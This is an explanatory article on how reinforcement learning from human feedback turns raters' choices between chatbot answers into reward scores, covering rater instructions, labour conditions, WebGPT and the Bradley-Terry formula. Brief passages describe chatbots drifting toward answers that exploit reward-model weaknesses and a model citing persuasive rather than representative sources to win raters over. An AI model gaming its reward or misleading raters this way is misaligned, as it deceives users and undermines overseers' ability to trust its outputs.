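# Learning from Human Raters' Choices Between Chatbot Answers: Comparisons, Disagreement and Factual Accuracy

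## How rater choices come to train a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains chatbots on people's choices between answers. A rater, who may be a paid contractor, a crowdworker or an ordinary user, picks the better of two answers to the same question. The developer uses many such comparisons to build a second program, the reward model, which predicts what raters would pick. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes RLHF as the dominant technique for bringing language models into line with human goals after their initial training.

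Raters' choices only partly reflect factual accuracy, meaning whether the claims in an answer are true rather than whether raters believe them. Judging by published instructions, most developers ask raters which answer is better overall and list accuracy as one of several criteria. A true answer can therefore lose a comparison, and training then pushes the chatbot away from that answer.

All the sections that follow use one invented example. A user asks whether a person standing on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. Answer A is a confident yes, which is wrong because the wall, though very long, is only a few metres wide, far too narrow to make out from that distance. Answer B is a plain, correct no. Five raters compare the answers, and three choose A while two choose B.

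### Language models, fine-tuning and reward

The core of a chatbot is a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text. The model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from the tokens before it, and repeats this to build an answer one token at a time (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can produce a yes on one try and a no on the next.

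The probabilities come from pre-training, in which the developer adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers, in current systems) until the model predicts a huge collection of human-written text as well as it can. This trains the model to produce likely text, which may be false. For example, the legend about the Great Wall and its debunking both appear in plenty of writing. Coyne notes that a model that has only been pre-trained tends to reproduce the patterns in its training text, including harmful and biased ones.

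Fine-tuning is further training of the same model on a smaller, chosen body of material. In its simplest form, called supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a set of questions and the model learns to imitate them. This teaches the model to follow instructions and keep to a format. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the limits of this method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Good answers are slow and expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity there is rarely one correct answer to imitate.

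Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers for the chatbot to copy. The chatbot produces an answer and receives a single number, called the reward. A training algorithm then shifts the parameters so that answers with high rewards become more probable and answers with low rewards less so. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. A conversation has no score, so RLHF uses raters to supply one.

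### The four steps

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how they trained InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, and gave numbers for each step. They started with a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning.

1. Sample several answers. The developer takes a question and has the chatbot answer it more than once, sometimes adding answers from other models. For InstructGPT the team collected between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 training questions.

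2. Have raters compare them. OpenAI's contractors, a team of about 40, ranked the answers to each question from best to worst. A ranking contains a comparison for every pair of answers, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give thirty-six. Where several raters judge the same pair, the developer must also decide whether to keep the majority's choice or to record the split.

3. Fit a reward model. The usual starting point is a language model whose last layer the developer swaps for one that puts out a single number. Training adjusts this model until the answers that raters chose tend to score above the answers they rejected, under a formula (the Bradley-Terry model) in which the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. The finished reward model can score answers that no rater has ever read.

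4. Train the chatbot to score higher. The chatbot answers a fresh supply of questions, about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human judgments attached. The reward model scores each answer and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot accordingly. Developers usually add a KL penalty, a charge for moving the chatbot's answers away from those of the reference model, which is the chatbot as it was before this step. Liu and colleagues give the reason: a reward model is imperfect, and without the charge a chatbot may drift towards answers that exploit its weaknesses.

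The reward model mainly saves human labour. Ouyang and colleagues ran the last step for 256,000 rounds of question and answer, and having contractors judge each one as it appeared would have been far too slow. The chatbot therefore learns from a prediction of what raters would choose rather than directly from the raters. If raters tend to prefer confident errors like answer A, a reward model that predicts their choices well will score such errors highly.

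The procedure comes from work on simulated robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had contractors compare pairs of one- to two-second clips and showed that about an hour of human feedback could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to text and released nearly 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred summaries from the smaller model trained on this feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times that size trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from one task to whatever customers typed in, and raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

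Developers have since changed or dropped several of the steps. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model compares the answers instead of a human rater. In mathematics and competitive programming, where software can check an answer, developers can reward correctness by rule. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) present *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public collection of more than 40,000 rated pairs from the chip maker NVIDIA. They argue that human feedback still matters for tasks that software cannot check, such as writing an engaging story.

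A developer can also run the last step without hiring any raters. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, uses questions from an older public dataset without training on the raters' choices stored with them, and scores the chatbot's answers with an existing, freely available reward model. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that the balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is unknown.

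### Why developers ask for comparisons

Training on raters' choices avoids the need to write a description of a good answer and reward the chatbot for meeting it. Christiano and colleagues explained why such descriptions are hard to write, using the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to express that goal as a function of the robot's sensors, and a robot trained on a rough approximation may satisfy the formula without doing what its designer wanted. Text has the same problem. For years researchers scored summaries with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how far a summary's wording overlaps with a reference text. Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries optimised for ROUGE with summaries optimised for their reward model's score, and human judges rated the second group better.

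Asking people to write ideal answers avoids the formula but demands a lot of the writer. Choosing between answers is easier than writing one, just as most people can tell a good backflip from a bad one without being able to do a backflip themselves. Lambert considers this one of the core intuitions for why comparison data works so well.

Raters could instead give each answer an absolute mark, say from one to seven. But a mark of five means little until raters agree on what a five looks like, and a strict rater and a lenient one can put answers in the same order while giving them different marks. Raters don't need a shared scale to compare answers. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains, and just as useful for learning what they wanted. OpenAI's contractors both ranked InstructGPT's answers and marked each one for overall quality, but the reward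 model learned from the rankings, and Lambert reports that this is still common practice.

Comparisons are convenient, but they can reward false answers, because the winner only has to be better than the other answer on the screen. Lambert points out that a chatbot can still learn something useful from the least bad answer, even when every answer on offer is wrong. But if both answers about the Great Wall had been yes, one of them would still have won, and the chatbot would have moved towards a false answer.

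### Three questions a rater may be answering

A recorded choice of A over B looks the same whichever question the rater was answering. There are at least three possible questions, and the three-to-two split over the Great Wall means something different under each.

When raters are asked which answer is more accurate, there is a right choice, and three of the five have made a mistake. Some projects ask about accuracy separately. Stiennon and colleagues had raters mark a sample of summaries for accuracy alone, but they defined accuracy as agreement with the original post, so a faithful summary of a false post would count as accurate. Raters for *REPA* (2025), a Russian-language dataset, compare two chatbots on one type of error at a time and can answer that both did well or both did badly.

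Raters are usually asked which answer is better overall, so they weigh accuracy alongside other qualities. Stiennon and colleagues gave raters comparing summaries a list of six qualities in descending order of weight. Accuracy came third, after capturing the essence of the post and being clear. Wang and colleagues encouraged their raters to check claims on the internet. They also told raters of programming answers to consider whether the code had enough comments, and raters of answers in other languages to penalise replies in the wrong language.

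Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI had InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while producing the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned from choices made with helpfulness as the first priority. A chatbot trained this way may still become more truthful, since a false answer is seldom much help.

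Suppose the five raters were answering this second question. A rater who knows that the wall is invisible from the Moon should still choose B, because A gets wrong the one thing the user wanted to know. A rater who does not know, and does not look it up, can judge only by the remaining criteria, such as clarity, detail and apparent competence. A confident wrong answer can do well on all of them. A later section covers the evidence on how often this happens with real raters.

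If five raters are asked which answer they like more and they disagree, none of them is mistaken, because the split reflects their tastes. Raters for *REPA* judge each type of error, then pick a winner on overall impression, following their own preferences rather than strict rules. Raters for *Cheems* (2025), a project on reward models for Chinese, first mark answers against written criteria, then break ties by overall user preference, without detailed criteria. Ordinary users often get even less guidance. Lambert reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT offered him two answers so similar in content that he uses it as an example of how noisy such choices can be.

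Instructions to raters do not always separate questions of accuracy and harm from personal taste. The guiding principle for borderline cases in InstructGPT's final evaluations was to ask "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". Raters who had already checked facts and weighed harms therefore settled these cases by personal taste.

Coyne distinguishes three roles that a rater's judgment might have. Raters may be extending the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time for, in which case the developer can overrule them at will. They may be providing evidence, either about a fact or about what the wider community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide, as representatives of the public. Any of these roles could be reasonable for a question of taste or manners. For the question of whether the Great Wall is visible, only the evidence role makes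 much sense, because the answer doesn't depend on what most raters think.

Few instructions tell raters which role they are in. Coyne again cites InstructGPT, whose contractors were told to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but not whether to apply company policy, their own sense of those words or the community's. He recommends that developers split the judgment into separate dimensions and treat each according to its kind. For accuracy, that would mean choosing raters for their knowledge and asking them directly whether a claim is true.

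A single overall choice does not show which qualities of an answer the rater preferred. Liu and colleagues reproduce a real comparison in which a person asked who the president of South Africa was. One chatbot replied only with the name Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which had the right name but was also longer, more courteous and more careful, any of which could have been the reason.

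## How raters are asked to compare answers

Before a rater sees anything, a developer chooses the question, the answers to compare, how to show them, which replies the rater can give and what criteria to write down. Two projects published enough detail to follow these decisions. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released NVIDIA's predecessor to the HelpSteer3 collection in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, along with the guidelines its raters used. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI had raters compare answers that came with quotations from the web. Most companies keep their instructions private, so much of what outsiders know about commercial projects comes from leaked documents and interviews with raters.

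### Questions and candidate answers

The questions may come from users, public collections or the raters themselves. Nakano and colleagues took 98% of theirs from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. IBTimes Australia reported in *Inside Project Lily* that OpenAI hired hundreds of contractors for this. Because the contractors are judging answers to someone else's question, they first write a summary of what the user was trying to do. They also see a summary of that user's earlier chats.

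On Outlier, a platform run by the data company Scale AI, raters often write the question themselves. A Spanish mathematician who works there described the routine in La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* (October 2026). He receives a topic and writes a prompt about it, the model returns two answers, and at least one must contain an error. This gives a reward model plenty of mistakes to learn from, but the comparisons then come from questions the chatbot answers unusually badly.

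Lambert raises the open question of whether raters who write their own prompts will favour answers that agree with them. Someone who believes the legend about the Great Wall could ask about it and then choose answer A for confirming it. Having different people write the prompts and choose the answers would avoid this, but it makes long conversations impractical because the chat has to continue in real time. In some projects, raters choose an answer at every turn, and the chat usually continues from that answer. If the rater chose A, the next reply would build on a false claim.

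The candidate answers normally come from the chatbot in training or a closely related model. Lambert explains that models write differently, so comparisons between answers from unrelated models are less useful for training the chatbot. Developers therefore collect new comparisons as the chatbot changes, and Meta did so in 14 stages for Llama 2. Nakano and colleagues were less strict and pooled answers from models of several sizes and training methods, because they had already paid for many of those comparisons to evaluate the models and did not want to waste them.

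### The screen and the reply options

Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science, since few people have studied how small changes affect users. For example, he says people can think a chatbot is less intelligent if it replies too fast, even though they want their answer sooner.

An answer's position on the screen may matter too. The HelpSteer2 raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that raters may favour whatever they read last. Randomising the order would have ruled out the first explanation.

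Rating screens also differ in the replies they allow.

| Setting | What the rater can choose | Tie allowed? | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, 2021 | Five options, from "A much better" to "B much better" | Yes | Nakano and colleagues |
| Anthropic's early chatbots, 2022 | Eight-point scale between two answers | No | Lambert |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 | Three strengths in each direction, or "neither response is valid" | No | Wang and colleagues |
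| Arena, a public voting site | One answer or the other | Yes | Lambert |
| Thumbs button in a chat product | Up or down for a single answer | No second answer to compare | Lambert |
| Project Lily, 2026 | A mark from one to seven for each of several answers | Equal marks are possible | IBTimes Australia |

Developers disagree about whether to let raters call a tie. Wang and colleagues left the option out because they wanted raters to look harder for differences, but some raters still wrote in their comments that the two answers were equal. Nakano and colleagues allowed ties and trained on them as soft labels of 0.5, so that neither answer counted as the winner.

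Letting raters reject both answers stops a false answer from winning just because the other is also false. The HelpSteer2 guidelines include the example of a question about what time it is in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco. The two answers are 8pm and 10pm, but the correct time is 5am the next day, or 4am during daylight saving time. HelpSteer2's raters could mark both answers as invalid, and Wang and colleagues excluded those judgments from the data.

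Graded scales record how strongly a rater feels, but developers often discard that information. Lambert notes that ratings on Anthropic's eight-point scale became a win or loss before training, and Nakano and colleagues merged "better" with "much better". Without that information, three raters who find answer A slightly more pleasant to read outvote two who know it is false. Wang and colleagues kept the strength ratings and used them in some of their reward models.

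Comparisons can also reveal differences that separate marks do not show. The HelpSteer2 raters marked each answer for helpfulness on a five-point scale before comparing the pair. When two answers had the same mark, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

### Written criteria in HelpSteer2-Preference

The HelpSteer2 guidelines list four criteria in order of priority: following the user's instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. When two criteria conflict, raters should favour the one higher on the list. Under correctness, the guidelines contain five rules:

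- A factually correct answer should beat an incorrect one.
- Raters should search the internet when they are unsure about correctness.
- A misleading or incomplete answer counts as less correct than a complete one.
- If the question rests on a false premise, the better answer is the one that challenges it.
- If a question has no definite answer, the better answer is the one that expresses uncertainty.

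Raters also have to say how strongly they prefer the answer they chose. "Slightly better" is for answers that are equally correct and differ only in minor ways or in matters of personal taste. "Much better" applies when one answer is correct and the other is not. If everything else is equal, raters should prefer the shorter answer.

By these rules, all five raters in the Great Wall example should record B as much better than A. Both answers respond to the question, so they tie on instruction following, and raters compare them on correctness next. But raters only have to search when they are unsure, so this instruction works best for those who know the limits of their knowledge. Someone who has heard since childhood that the wall is visible from the Moon may feel no doubt, and so have no reason to look it up.

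Placing instructions above correctness can also favour a false answer. In another example from the guidelines, a user wants four ways to increase the emission of oxygen, labelled with lower-case letters starting from d. The losing answer uses capital letters and claims that faster respiration in living things can add oxygen to the air, when respiration consumes it. The sample justification mentions the capital letters first and the biology second. Both faults are in the same answer, so the order makes no difference here. If the accurate answer had used the capitals, a rater following the stated priority would have chosen the answer with the false biology, unless they decided that a factual error outweighed a labelling mistake.

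Wang and colleagues asked raters to explain their choices in writing and used a language model to sort the explanations. The model classed 61.4% of them as discussing correctness, but that category included completeness, so a remark that one answer covered more of the topic would count. When the same model checked for truthfulness specifically, it found it in only 16.0% of explanations. Many of the questions may have involved no factual dispute, and a rater can check a claim without mentioning it. Still, 16.0% is probably closer to the share of choices for which raters gave truth as a reason.

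Only 5.9% of explanations mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness, and 1.4% mentioned that an answer agreed with the user or matched the user's style. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidance kept raters focused on substance. These percentages are weak evidence for that, because people who have just read a list of approved criteria are likely to explain their choices in those terms, whatever swayed them.

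### What the developer keeps

A developer may collect much more data than it trains on. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had Scale AI give each pair of answers to between three and five raters. They averaged the three most similar ratings for each pair and rounded the result to the nearest whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs where those three ratings were more than two points apart. They also excluded another 22% of the pairs, which averaged out at zero, leaving 7,118 pairs for training.

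Such filtering removes careless outliers and makes the remaining ratings much more consistent, but it can also remove the people who were right. Suppose the three raters who chose answer A all recorded it as "better", or two points, while the two who correctly chose B recorded "much better", three points in the other direction. The three ratings for A are the closest together, so the procedure would discard the two for B as outliers and store "A is better" with no trace of disagreement.

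The stored explanations could help a developer catch such a case, since a rater who chose B would probably have written that the wall is too narrow to see. Wang and colleagues published the explanations alongside the ratings. They also trained models to write an explanation before picking the better answer, but on their main test those models did worse than models trained on the ratings alone.

### Contractors and crowdworkers

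Trained contractors can check the most, because a developer can select them for their knowledge, test them on sample tasks and pay for the time that checking takes. Lambert says a small contract with a data company costs about $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The developer can expect to throw out much of the early work as both sides settle what they want. Expertise raises the price. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports research by Julián Posada of Yale University, who found Outlier advertising up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States. Cardiologists write complicated heart cases, review the chatbot's reports and rank its answers. Outlier offered up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines.

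Hiring knowledgeable people helps only if they are given questions they know about. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report on raters at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic who worked on Google's chatbot. These raters had been free to skip questions that required expertise they lacked, for example in coding or mathematics. GlobalLogic reportedly told them to stop skipping such questions, rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better qualified.

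Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, which requires no special knowledge. It added that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help the company measure how well its systems work. If so, an uninformed rating would distort Google's measurement of Gemini's performance without directly training the model. The damage would be greater in a project that used the same ratings to train a reward model. Unless somebody acted on the attached note, the reward model would learn only that answer A did well.

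Reports from 2025 described similar problems. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* summarised the Guardian's interviews with GlobalLogic raters, who earned $16 to $21 an hour. The generalists had to verify answers about astrophysics, architecture and medicine under tight deadlines and changing guidelines. One was told to work faster while handling material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google again denied that the ratings directly affect its models. GlobalLogic also employed specialists. Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors* relays a WIRED report that many of GlobalLogic's "super raters" held master's degrees or doctorates, and that more than 200 contractors lost their jobs in August 2025.

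Time pressure matters for accuracy because checking a claim takes longer than judging how well an answer reads. Google's raters described this pressure before Gemini. In Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, contractors reviewing answers from Bard, Google's previous chatbot, said they worked at great speed for as little as $14 an hour. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications specialist on a project for a leading AI laboratory reports that the client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay from anyone who ran over. Under those terms, a rater who runs over while checking a doubtful claim loses money.

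Some raters don't actually compare the answers. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* relays accounts from September 2026 of contractors who were removed from OpenAI projects because they had a chatbot do the rating. Some of these projects involve more than 10,000 people. Another contractor, who had worked for several companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. That claim comes from one anonymous person, and nobody knows how common the practice is. Such behavior shows why developers pay reviewers to audit other raters' work, though OpenAI's reviewers aren't allowed to use AI detection tools.

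Crowdworkers, unlike contractors, traditionally do small tasks one at a time for whoever posts them. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) distinguishes outsourcing firms such as Sama, which employ their staff, from platforms such as Outlier, which pay independent workers by the task. A platform can reach many people and languages quickly, and Outlier claims more than 900,000 registered experts in 52 countries. Because platform workers are paid by the task, they have the same reason to hurry as Bianet's contractor had.

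The two groups have become harder to tell apart, since Outlier now advertises hourly rates and recruits doctors. La Nación reports on a study of 35 European workers on the platform, nearly all of whom had a university degree. They earned an average of €1,214 a month, but incomes ranged from barely €100 to more than €4,000. Working conditions have also led to lawsuits. Infobae reports that Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses in California, while denying that they had broken the law. The judge had not given the settlement final approval by 17 November 2026.

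### Users and public voting sites

Users cost the developer almost nothing and can judge some things better than contractors can. They know what they were trying to do, and they may find out within minutes whether a piece of code runs or a recipe works. They are often poorly placed to judge factual answers, because many people ask a chatbot questions they don't know the answer to. The person who asked about the Great Wall sees two confident replies, one yes and one no, and may pick one without checking either, and no guidelines require a search.

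A thumbs button collects even less information. The user rates a single answer, so a thumbs-up shows that the user liked it, but not whether it was better than another answer. Lambert notes that some training methods can learn from these single ratings. Some companies train on users' choices, while others use them only to evaluate models. A later section covers what happened when OpenAI used thumbs ratings in training GPT-4o.

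Public voting sites collect comparisons from anyone who visits. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two chatbots and votes for one of them or for a tie. Visitors bring a wide range of questions, including some on which they are experts, and the site does not have to hire them. They can vote on any basis, and citations and style can sway them, as a later section describes. The votes are used mainly to rank chatbots, but a developer that wants a high rank has a reason to train for whatever voters reward.

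### WebGPT and the rule of support

Nakano and colleagues made the fullest early attempt to have raters choose between answers based on accuracy. They trained versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to use a text-only web browser. The model could search with Bing, follow links, scroll and copy out quotations. It then wrote an answer from those quotations and cited them as references, so raters could check the answer without finding sources themselves.

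The model first learned to browse by imitating about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the same browser to research and answer questions. Nakano and colleagues then collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of the model's answers. They hired 56 contractors, most with at least an undergraduate degree, paid them by the hour and checked their work during a paid trial. Five of them provided about half of all the data, so the reward model learned largely from a few people.

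The full procedure for one comparison had seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy each reference is, if the answer relies on it.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for how well supported it is and how relevant it is to the question.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of information with different levels of support, and on coherence.
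7. Weigh everything up and give a final rating for overall usefulness.

In the fourth step, raters judged whether a claim was supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common knowledge. They did not have to research independently whether it was true, because Nakano and colleagues thought that would be difficult and subjective. Whether a source backs up a sentence is a much narrower question than whether the sentence is true, and the researchers expected raters to answer it more accurately and to agree more often.

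For the final rating, raters were to use their own judgment but roughly follow this order:

1. whether the answer contains unsupported information
2. whether it answers the core question
3. whether it offers other helpful information
4. how coherent it is, and whether its citations contain errors
5. how much irrelevant information it contains.

Support therefore came first, ahead even of answering the question. The HelpSteer2 guidelines, three years later, put following instructions at the top instead.

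This order helps answer B only if raters recognise answer A's claim as unsupported. If A cites a travel site that repeats the legend, a rater who trusts the site would mark the claim as supported. A rater who grew up with the legend might accept it as common knowledge without a source. Asking for support works well against claims that a chatbot has invented, because no page will back them up, but less well against popular errors, which many pages repeat.

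A comparison took about 10 minutes on average, so 21,500 comparisons would take roughly 3,600 hours. For most of the project, raters had to complete all seven steps in only 10% of comparisons. In the other 90%, they could skip everything except the final rating. Towards the end, Nakano and colleagues made the ratings for unsupported information and coherence compulsory in every comparison.

The researchers tracked consistency with about 100 comparisons that they and all the raters completed. Even with sources on the screen and detailed instructions, raters agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, counting a tie against a definite choice as half an agreement. A later section compares these figures with those from other projects.

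The reward model was trained only on the final rating, not on which claims a rater had marked as unsupported or which sources the rater distrusted. The claim-by-claim work could therefore affect training only by changing how raters made their final choice. Nakano and colleagues also tried having the reward model predict some of the other information raters gave, but it did not become significantly better at predicting their choices.

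### WebGPT's results

The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and used a reward model to pick the one with the highest score. Raters preferred its answers 68% of the time over those of a model trained only on demonstrations. When WebGPT was instead trained by reinforcement learning with the same kind of reward model, raters preferred its answers over that model's only 58% of the time.

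Nakano and colleagues tested this best version in three ways. In the first, raters followed the usual procedure to compare WebGPT's answers with those written by the human demonstrators, and preferred WebGPT's 56% of the time. On factual accuracy alone, the model did about as well as the demonstrators. Raters judged accuracy by whether sources supported the claims, so this means the model's claims matched its sources about as well as the demonstrators' claims matched theirs.

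The second test compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit, and raters preferred WebGPT's 69% of the time. For this test, Nakano and colleagues removed the citations, hired new raters and gave them only brief instructions. They told these raters to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious to them. Nakano and colleagues consider the comparison with demonstrators more meaningful, because answers without references are hard to check even with a search engine, and because Reddit's writers had different aims and a recognisably different style.

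The third test used TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The best WebGPT model gave true answers 75% of the time, and answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time. The second figure matters because a refusal to comment counts as true. GPT-3, when prompted to be helpful, replied "no comment" to 49% of the questions. WebGPT nearly always tried to answer, and it beat every version of GPT-3 on both measures but did worse than humans.

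The questions in TruthfulQA are the most similar to the Great Wall example, and WebGPT's results on them also showed the weakness of judging answers by whether sources support them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, WebGPT listed cuts and angry bystanders, while GPT-3 gave seven years of bad luck. But when asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, WebGPT used an unreliable source and answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues suspect that the training questions had not prepared WebGPT for questions meant to mislead.

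They also raise a more basic objection to their own method. A model rewarded for convincing references has an incentive to choose those that raters will find persuasive over those that fairly represent the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions, and they expected more capable models to make the problem worse. One remedy they suggest is debate, in which models look for evidence both for and against a claim. References from both sides would at least show a rater that the legend is disputed, whereas answer A's references give only the case for it.

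Citations may also make the remaining errors more harmful. Nakano and colleagues warn that WebGPT's answers look more authoritative than GPT-3's, so users may rely on them too much. They did not directly measure how often the model invented details, because raters struggled to spot subtle inventions even when they had the sources.

### Later variations

For two systems in 2022, DeepMind asked raters for more than a choice between answers. GopherCite backed its answers with passages copied word for word from web pages. Its raters judged separately whether an answer was a plausible reply to the question and whether the quoted passage supported it, and then chose between answers. GopherCite could decline to answer when its reward model gave every candidate a low score. For Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web, some raters chose the best reply in a conversation, while others tried to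 make the chatbot break a particular rule and then judged whether it had. DeepMind trained one reward model on the choices and another on the rule judgments, so a reply that raters would prefer could still lose reward for breaking a rule.

Recent projects handle accuracy in different ways. On Outlier, the Spanish mathematician judges each answer on accuracy and other criteria, then picks a winner and explains why. The HelpSteer projects rely on raters to do their own searching, a task Nakano and colleagues tried to spare them. OpenAI appears to separate reviewing style from checking facts. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, Project Lily's reviewers look for flattery, overuse of emojis and a patronising tone, but do not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. They reportedly earn more than $50 an hour, and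 one complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves.

Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team probably checks facts. If so, the way the company combines the two sets of ratings matters as much as either set of instructions, because a reviewer who checks only tone could give answer A full marks. Outsiders have little chance of finding out how the ratings are combined. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no openly released model comes with both its full human comparison data and the methods used to collect it.

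## Turning choices into a reward score

Raters choose between answers, but the last stage of training needs a separate number for each answer. Most reward models get that number from the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied the same formula in the 1920s, and chess Elo ratings use a rescaled version of it.

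### The Bradley-Terry formula

Suppose every answer has a strength, which is a positive number, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths added together. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 2, raters choose A with probability 3/(3 + 2), or 60%. In general:

P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

A reward model's output can be any number, including a negative one, so it is easier to write each strength as an exponential, p = e^r. Here r is the answer's score and e is about 2.718. Substituting this and dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives:

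P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The result depends only on the difference between the two scores, which is the logarithm of the odds that a rater will choose A.

| Score gap | Chance that the higher-scoring answer wins | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.405 | 60% | 1.5 to 1 |
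| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 |

The formula also follows from treating raters as noisy judges. In this model, a rater's impression of each answer equals its true score plus a random error, and the rater picks the answer that impressed them more. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that a general model of this kind reduces to Bradley-Terry under specific assumptions about the errors. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the errors as following a bell curve. Strictly, a bell curve gives a slightly different formula, due to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, but the two are close enough that the choice makes little practical difference.

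### The training loss

To fit the scores, the developer charges the reward model a penalty, called the loss, for each recorded comparison:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is small when the reward model gives a high probability to the rater's choice. It is 0.69 if the two answers have equal scores, 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 if the chosen answer trails by 2.

The training algorithm then takes a gradient step, a small change in whichever direction reduces the loss fastest. If the scores could move freely, each step would raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected answer's by the same amount. The step is proportional to the probability the reward model gave to the opposite choice, so the scores move most when the rater's choice had a low probability under the model. The probability of the opposite choice is 0.5 when the scores are level, 0.12 when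 the chosen answer leads by 2, and 0.88 when it trails by 2.

In a real reward model, the scores can't change independently, because the same parameters produce all of them. A training step that raises answer A's score may also raise the scores of other answers that sound equally confident. This is how the reward model learns to score answers that no rater has seen.

### Fitting the Great Wall choices

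Three raters chose the false answer A and two chose the correct answer B. Let g be A's lead over B. If the developer keeps all five comparisons, the total loss is:

−3 log σ(g) − 2 log σ(−g)

The three choices of A push the gap up with a combined force of 3 × (1 − σ(g)), and the two choices of B push it down with a force of 2 × σ(g). These forces balance when σ(g) = 0.6, which gives:

g = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405

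A single comparison with a soft label of 0.6 gives the same result. The reward model then fits the five raters' choices perfectly, and it scores the false answer 0.405 above the true one.

If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, widening the gap always lowers the loss. The loss is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, and it never reaches zero. Without other comparisons to constrain the scores, and without regularisation (a penalty for extreme parameter values), the fitted gap would grow without limit. A three-to-two split for A would then produce the same near-certain preference for A as a unanimous vote.

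Regularisation stops this growth, but the gap then depends on the size of the penalty. For example, a penalty of 0.05 times the square of the gap would stop it at about 1.63, which corresponds to an 84% chance of choosing A. The 84% results from the developer's choice of penalty, since the 60% figure is no longer in the data. Developers also limit the number of passes through the data. Meta trained the reward models for its Llama 2 chatbot on a single pass because longer training led to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples at the expense of new ones (*Llama 2*, 2023).

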